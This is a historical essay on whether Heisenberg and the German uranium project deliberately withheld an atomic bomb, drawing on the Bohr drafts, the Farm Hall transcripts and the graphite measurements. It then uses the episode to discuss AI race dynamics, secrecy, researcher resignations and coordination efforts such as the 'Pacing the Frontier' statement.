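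Bohr drafted a reply but never sent it. His family released the draft and ten related documents in February 2002, a decade early, after Michael Frayn's play *Copenhagen* (1998) revived public interest in the meeting. Physics Today's *Bohr letters clarify mystery* reports that Bohr was "greatly amazed" at how far Heisenberg's memory had deceived him, and wrote that he himself remembered every word. In Landsman's summary, Bohr recalled that Heisenberg was confident of a German victory and made clear that he was leading a programme to develop atomic weapons. Bohr also rejected the post-war claim that German physicists had wanted to prevent a bomb, according to Durrani (2002), in *New letters expose war-time secrets*. Durrani took the documents to reveal that Heisenberg had been working flat out on a bomb for two years. But Bohr knew only what he had understood Heisenberg to tell him, and the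 project's own reports from those years deal mostly with reactors.

Neither Bohr's nor Heisenberg's memory of their 1941 meeting is very reliable. In the Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*, director Finn Aaserud urges caution about Bohr's unfinished drafts because Bohr wrote them at least sixteen years later and repeatedly got the date of the meeting wrong. Heisenberg also got the date wrong, placing the visit in late October. Bohr remembered talking in his office, but Heisenberg remembered a different place.

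Bohr's account has independent support on one important point. Several physicists whom Heisenberg visited during the war, including Hendrik Kramers and Hendrik Casimir in the Netherlands, remembered that until 1943 he expected Germany to win and thought this the best available outcome. Gottstein, who defends Heisenberg, accepts that Heisenberg expected a German victory in 1941 and explains that he feared Soviet rule even more than German domination. Heisenberg's account of a proposed agreement among physicists has no comparable support. Weizsäcker confirmed it, but he had only heard about the conversation from Heisenberg. Gottstein thinks Bohr broke off the conversation before Heisenberg could raise the idea, although Heisenberg told Jungk that he had asked and that Bohr had answered.

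The only known account from the time is a letter Heisenberg wrote to his wife, Elisabeth, over three nights of the visit. Powers introduced it in The New York Review of Books in August 2003. Heisenberg wrote that during political talk at Bohr's house it had "automatically" fallen to him to defend the German system, and that he was surprised at the Danes' hatred or fear, since they were living so well. On his last evening, Bohr read aloud and Heisenberg played a Mozart sonata. The letter supports Bohr's memory of a visitor who spoke up for Germany, and it suggests that he and Bohr did not fall out at once. It doesn't mention bombs, but Heisenberg could hardly have put a military secret in a letter home.

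Elisabeth Heisenberg later gave another explanation in her memoir. She wrote that her husband wanted to signal that Germany neither would nor could build a bomb, hoping that the Americans would abandon theirs and never use one on Germany. This is a believable motive for a patriot, but it does not show that he was trying to keep a bomb from Hitler.

### What the internees said about their motives

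At Farm Hall, after the news of Hiroshima, Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had not made a bomb because, on principle, none of them had wanted to. If they had all wanted Germany to win, he said, they would have succeeded. Hahn did not believe this but was very glad that they had failed. Bagge called it "absurd" for Weizsäcker to say that he had not wanted success, and added that it might be true of him but not of everyone.

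Wirtz's remarks support both sides. He thought it characteristic that the Germans had made the discovery and not used it, while the Americans had used it. But he also said that with a proper start in 1939 and an all-out effort, "everything would have been all right". Heisenberg said that the scientists had not been "100% anxious" to do it, but that the state trusted them so little that it would have been hard to get the project through even if they had wanted to.

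Hahn sounds sincere, but he had little to do with the project and so had almost nothing to withhold. Bagge is a more useful witness because he had worked on enrichment and evidently wanted it to succeed. In his diary he complained that some of Germany's "best physicists" had done nothing to help isolate uranium-235. Dahn found that when Bagge and Diebner published the diary in 1957, they edited the entries to suggest that the Germans had never thought seriously about building a bomb. The original entries are good evidence that some leading physicists did little for enrichment, and that at least one colleague resented it. This is hard to reconcile with Jungk's story of a shared decision, but less so with Powers's account, in which Heisenberg kept his intentions to himself.

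In the written statement they agreed on 8 August, the internees said that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. They did not mention conscience. But the day before, Weizsäcker had predicted that history would record that the Germans under Hitler had developed a peaceful uranium engine, meaning a reactor, while the Americans and the English had made "this ghastly weapon of war". Gottstein thinks Weizsäcker was only pointing out a paradox. But the German reactor had never worked, and Weizsäcker had told Army Ordnance in 1940 that a reactor could produce an explosive.

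Weizsäcker is also a poor witness to his own motives. Long after the war, he told a biographer that he had hoped the new weapon would give him political influence, which he might use to persuade Hitler to end the war. He gave up the idea when he realised in 1941 that a bomb was beyond Germany's means. If this is true, he did not oppose the weapon on principle.

In *Alsos* (1947), Samuel Goudsmit made the opposite charge, that the Germans had failed because they did not understand the physics and had then excused their failure by claiming that they only ever wanted a peaceful reactor. Laue called this claim the *Lesart* in a 1959 letter. Dahn thinks it grew out of how the prisoners came to terms emotionally with the war after Hiroshima. He also thinks writers on both sides have been wrong to treat the transcripts as conclusive evidence, because the prisoners contradicted one another so often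 that a quotation can be found to support almost any theory.

Dahn is right that the transcripts can't settle what any one man wanted in 1941. They are better evidence of whether the group had a common purpose. If the physicists had agreed to hold back, someone would probably have mentioned it that night. Peierls notes that apart from Weizsäcker's tentative remark, nobody gave moral objections as a reason for not having made a bomb.

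### Powers's evidence and his critics

Powers's best wartime evidence is a message that Fritz Reiche, a German physicist, carried to the United States in 1941 from his colleague Fritz Houtermans. It warned that many physicists were working on a bomb, but added that Heisenberg "tries to delay the work as much as possible". Morrison (1993) points out in *Variation on an Enigma* that Germany was winning the war at the time, so Houtermans was not preparing an excuse for defeat.

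Peierls replied that Houtermans was not part of the project, and that since nobody was building a bomb, the rest of the message was hard to accept too. That inference goes a little too far, because Houtermans could have been wrong about the project and right about Heisenberg. Peierls himself mentions that the publisher Paul Rosbaud made a similar claim. But without an example of something Heisenberg delayed, the message is better evidence of his friends' beliefs than of his actions.

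Powers also relies on Copenhagen. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1991, he argued that Heisenberg had committed treason by telling Bohr about a secret weapons programme, since there is no evidence that anyone had authorised him to. Jeremy Bernstein found this absurd, replying that Heisenberg was "not especially courageous" and had given no sign of ever knowingly betraying Germany. Bernstein was relying on his view of Heisenberg's character. Powers was right that an unauthorised disclosure would have been dangerous, but that would not explain why Heisenberg took the risk. Powers also believed that Heisenberg had drawn a reactor for Bohr, whereas Landsman reads the drafts as matching Heisenberg's account that the two men did not discuss technical matters.

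Heisenberg also showed little zeal before Speer. His son Martin pointed out in The New York Review of Books in January 1992 that the physicists still found plenty of time for seminars and for papers on other subjects. Frayn, writing there in 2002, agreed with Powers that they showed a "fatal lack of zeal" compared with the Allies, and said that Holton thought so too.

Powers infers that Heisenberg discouraged the government on purpose. He thinks the Germans, having started in 1939, could have tested a bomb in 1943, two years before the Americans. Peierls answered that Powers was comparing the start of German laboratory research with the start of American industrial work. Britain and the United States had been doing similar research since about early 1940, so the Germans were at most six months ahead. Heisenberg also seems to have believed his own advice, because at Farm Hall he was apparently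 the last to accept that the Americans had made a bomb.

What Heisenberg told the authorities is an even bigger problem for Powers, because a man who wanted to kill the project had good reason to keep quiet about plutonium and the Allies' work. Landsman points out that Heisenberg explained to military audiences at least twice in 1942 that reactors would produce plutonium, although Elisabeth Heisenberg repeated her husband's claim that the scientists had kept this to themselves. Walker found that the scientists also stressed in 1942 how hard the Americans seemed to be working, whereas Powers wrote that they never warned officials what the Allies might be doing.

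Some of Powers's critics overstate the scientists' eagerness to build a bomb. Bernstein claims that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker worked enthusiastically to make a nuclear weapon from 1939 until 1942. Powers replied that he knew of no evidence for the enthusiasm, and the small amount of work on explosives supports him. Bernstein also points to Heisenberg's compromises with the regime, such as a 1943 article, approved by the SS, which argued that relativity would have come about without Einstein. The article reflects badly on Heisenberg, but it doesn't show that he wanted a bomb.

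Paul Lawrence Rose argued that a German cultural tradition going back to Luther taught people to think of freedom as inward and to leave moral responsibility to the state. In his view, this allowed Heisenberg to serve a criminal regime and later deceive himself about it. Nationalism helps explain why Heisenberg stayed in Germany and hoped it would win. But Laue grew up in the same culture and kept his distance from the regime, and Erwin Planck, the son of the physicist Max Planck, was executed after the 1944 plot against Hitler. Landsman adds that Rose either left out whatever favoured Heisenberg or turned it against him.

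Rose also emphasized a letter that Heisenberg supposedly wrote in 1970 to Ruth Anshen, the editor of a book series. In it he claimed that he, Hahn and Laue had "falsified the mathematics" to prevent a German bomb. Rose thought the letter was genuine and that Heisenberg was lying. It would be by far the clearest claim of sabotage in Heisenberg's name, but nobody can find the original, and Bernstein and Giberson both doubt that he wrote it. Hahn was a chemist and Laue did no work for the project, so neither had any calculations to falsify.

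Powers responded that Goudsmit had a personal grievance. The Nazis had murdered Goudsmit's parents at Auschwitz, and for a time he blamed Heisenberg, who had sent only a letter of support when asked to help them. Bernstein, who knew Goudsmit well, did not think Goudsmit blamed Heisenberg personally. Goudsmit had softened by 1977, when he wrote to Peierls that he and his colleagues resented that Heisenberg, "our idol, wasn't any better than we are".

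When Bohr's drafts appeared, Powers replied that they contained nothing new about what Heisenberg had done in Germany, and that Heisenberg's advice to officials was stronger evidence than any conversation in Copenhagen. This ranking is reasonable, but it leaves Powers relying mainly on advice that was accurate and that Heisenberg apparently believed. Powers admitted in his book that there was "an element of irreducible uncertainty" about Heisenberg's motives.

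### Refusal, delay, indifference and relief

The German project might have stayed small because the physicists refused to build a bomb, deliberately worked slowly, or did not care much about the work. They might also have felt relieved that nobody asked them to build one. The surviving documents are much better evidence about some of these possibilities than about others.

The German government never ordered a bomb, so Heisenberg had no order to refuse. A refusal would have been the easiest form of withholding to document, because it would have involved a request and a reply. Heisenberg had offers from American universities before the war and could have emigrated, but he chose to stay, and he joined the project when the army called him up.

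Evidence of deliberate delay might include a false figure, a concealed result or a private note about a scientist's intentions. Apart from Houtermans's message, there is little such evidence from the war. Heisenberg's openness about plutonium counts against deliberate delay, as does his determination to finish a reactor, which he knew was a step towards a bomb. Accurate advice to Speer could still have been a milder kind of delay, but that would be almost impossible to detect.

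Indifference to the bomb fits the wartime record best. It would explain why Heisenberg worked hard on the reactor, kept up his other physics and never properly calculated the critical mass. On 1 October 1941, soon after returning from Copenhagen, he wrote to a friend that using atomic energy for large-scale destruction was *Phantasterei*, or imagination run wild, though he did not rule it out for the distant future. He may have been playing down secret work, but he would also have written this if he thought a bomb was too remote to worry about.

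Relief is harder to document because it need not have changed what Heisenberg did. The evidence for it comes almost entirely from his own statements after the war, when he had an obvious interest in claiming it. He could still plausibly have felt it, even if he had given the bomb little thought. But relief wouldn't show what he would have done if Speer had ordered a bomb, and Landsman notes that Heisenberg never said in his memoirs that he would have refused.

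## How the episode is used in arguments about AI research

Writers on AI cite the German uranium project to warn against imaginary races, to argue for secrecy, or to show how clever people can neglect to ask what their work is for. They seldom cite it to praise the physicists' restraint. These arguments depend on different parts of the history, some much better established than others.

### A race against a rival that had dropped out

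Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) argues that supporters of the Manhattan Project mistakenly believed they were racing Germany to the bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, and others pressed for an American bomb because they feared a German one. Germany decided against a comparable effort in 1942, so Belfield concludes that the main effect of their advocacy was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. He finds the same mistake in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, but a new estimate in 1961 put the number at four.

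Belfield worries that AI researchers will persuade themselves to begin a similar sprint towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He thinks the most likely cause is fear of China, and that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $84 billion a year. If the rival turned out not to be sprinting, the project would only have brought the danger closer. He therefore wants researchers to check first whether the rival is sprinting, for instance by tracking government spending, large computing facilities and prominent scientists who suddenly stop publishing.

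Belfield's premise about Germany is broadly correct, but some details are more doubtful. He says that Hitler made the decision, and that he made it partly because Heisenberg could not rule out igniting the atmosphere. The claim about the atmosphere appears to rest on an odd recollection of Speer's. The timing is a bigger problem. Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941, two months before Army Ordnance began its review, so American scientists could not have learned of the German decision by then, even with perfect intelligence. When a reader accused Belfield of hindsight, he pointed out that he had called the scientists "arguably right, ex ante", meaning on what they knew at the time.

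His argument works better for the later years of the war, though it isn't clear that good information would have changed much. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb project to deter. Another reader noted that Rotblat's colleagues had the same information. The Manhattan Project had begun out of fear of a German bomb, but by then it no longer depended on that fear.

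Belfield mentions that the Americans expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a bomb, when it took four years after the war, and he doesn't claim that people usually overestimate their rivals. The German case is a good reason to find out what a rival is doing, but it gives little support for assuming that the rival is doing nothing.

A rival's restraint also helps only if the other side can see and believe it. Germany's decision was secret, and even Houtermans's message that Heisenberg was delaying the work included a warning about a bomb. So even if the restraint claim were entirely true, the Allies would have had no good reason to slow down. A public announcement would hardly have helped, since a government secretly building a bomb might have announced the same thing.

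AI companies can see much more of each other's progress because they sell what they make. The competition is real, but it is harder to know what a rival would do if one side slowed down. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Bessent was making a prediction about China's intentions, which Belfield would advise testing.

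### Secrecy and the graphite story

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws a different lesson in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants American AI companies to protect their unpublished methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a finished AI system) from Chinese spies. As a precedent, he cites Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret, which Bohr opposed because he believed secrecy had no place in physics.

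In Aschenbrenner's account, Enrico Fermi had new measurements in the autumn of 1940 suggesting that graphite would work as a moderator. Szilard asked him not to publish them. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. A few months later Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Without Fermi's figures, Aschenbrenner writes, the Germans could not correct the error, and they turned to heavy water, "a decisive wrong path that ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort".

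Heisenberg also blamed Bothe after the war. But in *Myths of nuclear graphite in World War II, with original translations* (European Physical Journal H, 2025), Patrick Park, Sebastian Herzele and Timothy Koeth reworked the wartime measurements and came to a different conclusion.

Physicists express how readily a nucleus captures neutrons as a cross-section, a kind of effective target area. For carbon they measure it in millibarns, and a good moderator has a low figure. Heisenberg had predicted about 3 millibarns for pure carbon, and Höcker calculated that a graphite reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. In January 1941 Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen placed a neutron source in a sphere of graphite bricks from Siemens and measured how far the neutrons spread. They calculated the capture cross-section from

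σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, σₛ measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons, and L is the diffusion length. A length of 36 centimetres gave 9.2 millibarns. Bothe then burned some of the graphite to see how much of this came from impurities. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, which left 7.5 for the carbon itself. If that was right, purer graphite would be little better.

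One of Bothe's mistakes was to use too low a value for σₛ, as the Americans also did. With the modern value, the Siemens graphite comes out at 7.7 millibarns instead of 9.2. He also missed the boron, because some of it escapes as vapour when graphite burns and the ash had not revealed it. Boron captures neutrons so strongly that a few atoms per million spoil graphite for a reactor. Heisenberg's explanation was that Bothe had left air between the bricks, but Park and colleagues calculate that even 1 percent air would have more than doubled the result.

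Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron in the graphite within months. Army Ordnance's survey of February 1942 mentioned it, but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. So the Germans had discovered at least part of what was wrong with Bothe's measurement without Fermi's help, before the army rejected graphite.

The Americans came close to giving up on graphite too. Fermi burned a sample within two weeks of Bothe and was just as puzzled that so much of the boron seemed to be missing. Szilard guessed that it was escaping, but a physicist at National Carbon, a large graphite manufacturer that had tested the same material, dismissed the idea. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited a Pennsylvania company that made graphite from an unusually pure local petroleum coke. A test pile of this graphite came within half a percent of a self-sustaining reaction in May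 1942. National Carbon then made its furnaces hotter and had its workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. The first reactor ran in Chicago that December. Its best graphite had a cross-section of 4.1 millibarns on the corrected scale, little more than half that of the Siemens material.

Siemens lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and Germany was short of coke even for steel. Park and colleagues conclude that Bothe was right to reject German graphite, although his reasoning was partly wrong.

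A little of Aschenbrenner's story remains plausible. In March 1942 Hanle mentioned a nearly boron-free sugar that could provide a pure sample of carbon, but he thought the work worthwhile only if anyone was still considering carbon. Bothe's result had apparently already reduced interest, and a low figure from Fermi might have revived it. (Fermi's first figure, 3.0 millibarns in April 1940, was nearly correct, but Park and colleagues think this was luck.) Germany would still have needed better coke and a government willing to spare it. Officials had also given up on a bomb because it would come too late, not because of heavy water.

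Aschenbrenner's case for better security doesn't depend on the graphite story. A thief who copies model weights gets a finished system that needs only computers to run, whereas the Germans would have learned from Fermi's number only that better graphite was worth looking for. The episode is weak evidence that secrecy decides technological races. Szilard's secrecy also wasn't moral restraint, since he hid results from Germany while urging his own side to build the bomb. Belfield points out that secrecy can keep a false race going. By his account, which follows Daniel Ellsberg's, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

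### Absorption in the work

In *Scientific blinders* (2019), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Talia Weiss treats the German physicists as a warning to young scientists like herself and to others, including AI researchers. She argues that enthusiasm for physics blinded them to what they were doing for the regime. When Gerlach asked at Farm Hall what they had been working for, Hahn listed technical aims such as building an engine and calculating the weight of atoms. Weiss also notes that the project's members worked harder as defeat approached.

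Her reading fits the evidence that Heisenberg was more indifferent to the bomb than opposed to it, but she pushes it too far in places. Hahn was on the edge of the project, so his answer reveals little about its leaders. She writes that Heisenberg and Harteck had worked out likely bomb designs, but Popp and colleagues found no work in the 1942 survey on how a bomb would function. She also suggests that moral questions first came up at Farm Hall, but the recordings began in July 1945 and can't show whether the men had raised them earlier. Some of the men also had a reason other than zeal to stay, because the work kept them from the front.

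None of this weakens her advice much, which is to ask early what the work is for and whether to refuse it. People can be too absorbed in a project to ask these questions, whether or not it is about to succeed.

Hardly anyone seems to hold up the German physicists as a model for AI researchers. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, runs from Leonardo da Vinci, who kept his submarine designs secret, to Szilard and Rotblat, but includes no member of the Uranium Club. One reader suggested Heisenberg as a possible saboteur, but called even that debatable. Michael Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* compares AI researchers with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and a 2023 article in The Atlantic recommends the example of the Chicago physicists who campaigned for limits on the bomb. These scientists are easier to learn from because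 they stated their objections at the time.

Another reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that such lists leave out the most successful cases, since nobody hears about a discovery that a scientist completely suppressed. The point is fair in general, but it gives little support to the claim that Heisenberg held back, because the Americans recovered nearly 400 of the German project's reports and historians have had decades to look for signs of suppression in them.

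### What a researcher can withhold

A researcher with moral doubts can refuse to work, withhold results, quietly make less effort, or agree with other researchers to hold back. The value of each option depends on whether somebody else will do the work anyway, whether others can see the restraint, and whether rivals join in.

Refusing to work is the most visible form of restraint. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and its competitor OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before his shares would have vested. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he also called on other staff to rethink their work. Emily Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that his post had drawn over 150 million views, but complained that he had not said what anyone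 should do. That is a little harsh, since CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he argued a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might eventually be necessary. Mrinank Sharma, the head of a safety team at Anthropic, had also resigned that February, in a letter that Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) calls cryptic.

A resignation probably draws attention to the work more than it slows it. Companies can hire replacements, and researchers who leave one company often join another. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes Google losing Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in a single month. AI systems are also replacing human labour in the research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face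 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If this continues, companies will lose less and less when a researcher leaves. Each scientist mattered more to the German project because it was so small.

Withholding results works only until somebody else finds them. Fermi and Bothe, on opposite sides of a war, ran almost the same experiment within two weeks of each other. After Hiroshima, the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to send an old paper to a researcher at an aircraft company. He admitted that the man could get it elsewhere, but published his refusal in order to raise the moral question. In AI, the leading companies already keep their methods from one another for commercial reasons. This may slow a company's competitors, but a researcher who wanted to slow the company itself would have to hide results from it.

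According to Powers, Heisenberg quietly made less effort than he could have. Holding back in this way could matter a great deal where a government depends on a few experts, and nobody in Germany wrote anything as persuasive as the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. It should matter less in a company where hundreds of people can do the same work. It also gives rivals no reason to slow down and colleagues no example to follow. The dispute over Heisenberg suggests that people may still be unable to tell holding back from indifference eighty years later. A researcher caught holding back would also struggle to get anyone to believe a warning about safety.

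Of these, only agreement deals directly with replacement, because it covers the people who would otherwise take over. Biologists reached such an agreement in the 1970s. Robert Pollack helped persuade Paul Berg to halt an experiment that would have put genes from a possibly cancer-causing virus into bacteria. Berg then called for a temporary moratorium on such work, and about 140 experts met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to decide on guidelines. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* imagines AI researchers similarly halting whole categories of work until they can be confident that it is safe. The agreement Heisenberg said he had proposed to Bohr would have started from a weaker position, with two men in an occupied city who had no way to check on anyone.

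AI company staff have begun to ask for the means to make an agreement. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not stop work or ask any company to slow down. The statement had 1,324 signatories within days, according to Simon Willison (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to a count he quotes, nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, but only about 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the statement "softpedaling".

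They are turning to government because of a prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows alone loses ground and the race continues. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies therefore want a neutral party to verify any slowdown. Signatures let people see that others share their worry, though they cannot provide that verification. In a comment preserved in a copy of the signatory list posted by akrolsmir (2026), Google engineer Jeff Klingner wrote that once researchers in both countries and at every company could see that others shared their worry, "that's when coordination becomes possible".

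Earlier in 2026, Google and OpenAI employees had used similar reasoning in an open letter about military AI. They wrote that pressure from the Pentagon "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They wanted their companies to keep refusing two uses, domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. A promise like that is much easier to check than a promise to slow research.

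Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" drew on nuclear history. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the acceleration of AI to a runaway chain reaction, and OpenAI's Alex Zhao feared that governments would take risks like those of the Manhattan Project, but neither mentioned Heisenberg.

### Staying or refusing

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. He stayed at the company, which he thought was trying its best.

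The case for staying is that if careful people leave, less careful people will build the same systems. Safety researchers may also need access to the newest models, and managers are more likely to listen to someone they work with. These reasons are serious, but they are also convenient for anyone who enjoys the work or is waiting for shares to vest. This kind of reasoning can be taken to extremes. Weizsäcker later said he had hoped a bomb would give him influence over Hitler. In a more ordinary case, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Bethe opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The government overruled them, and Belfield notes that they kept working on it. Someone who stays for influence should be able to name something their influence has changed and something that would make them leave.

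Those who refuse can argue that their skill would speed up the race whatever their intentions, and that their presence would make a reckless project look respectable. Rotblat's departure did not delay the American bomb, but he later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Such effects are hard to predict, and most people who resign will not have them. The case for refusing is therefore stronger for someone who thinks the work itself is wrong than for someone who is counting on their resignation to stop it.

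### Where the comparison breaks down

A German physicist who refused war work risked being sent to the front, and one who passed secrets abroad risked execution. AI researchers in democracies usually lose money and career prospects if they resign, criticise their employers or lobby for laws, but they have less excuse for silence than Heisenberg had. But Laue took no part in the uranium work even in Germany, so dictatorship only partly explains what his colleagues did.

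The war also gave German officials a reason to stop, because a bomb finished after the fighting ended would be useless to them. AI companies have no such deadline, since a system finished a year late may still be worth a fortune, and investors are paying for the next one. The German project had a single customer, the state, and if its physicists had all refused to work, no rival firm in Berlin could have hired them. If an AI company's staff leave on moral grounds, a competitor may take its market.

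A physicist who wanted to withhold a bomb could also tell more easily which work to avoid than an AI researcher can today. Reactor work was ambiguous, but separating uranium-235 for an explosive was plainly weapons work. The same AI model can write software, help with medical research and break into computers, so a researcher who wants to avoid capability work, meaning research that makes AI more powerful, may struggle to say where it begins. Even safety research can make a system more useful and so help to sell it.

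The restraint claim is about keeping a weapon from a particular tyrant. Some people who worry about AI fear that an authoritarian government will get it first, and for them the comparison with the 1940s is fairly close. Coxon and Hubinger instead fear that nobody will be able to control the most powerful systems, including their builders. On that view, it would not be enough for researchers in one country to hold back, however sincerely, if others went on to build the same thing.
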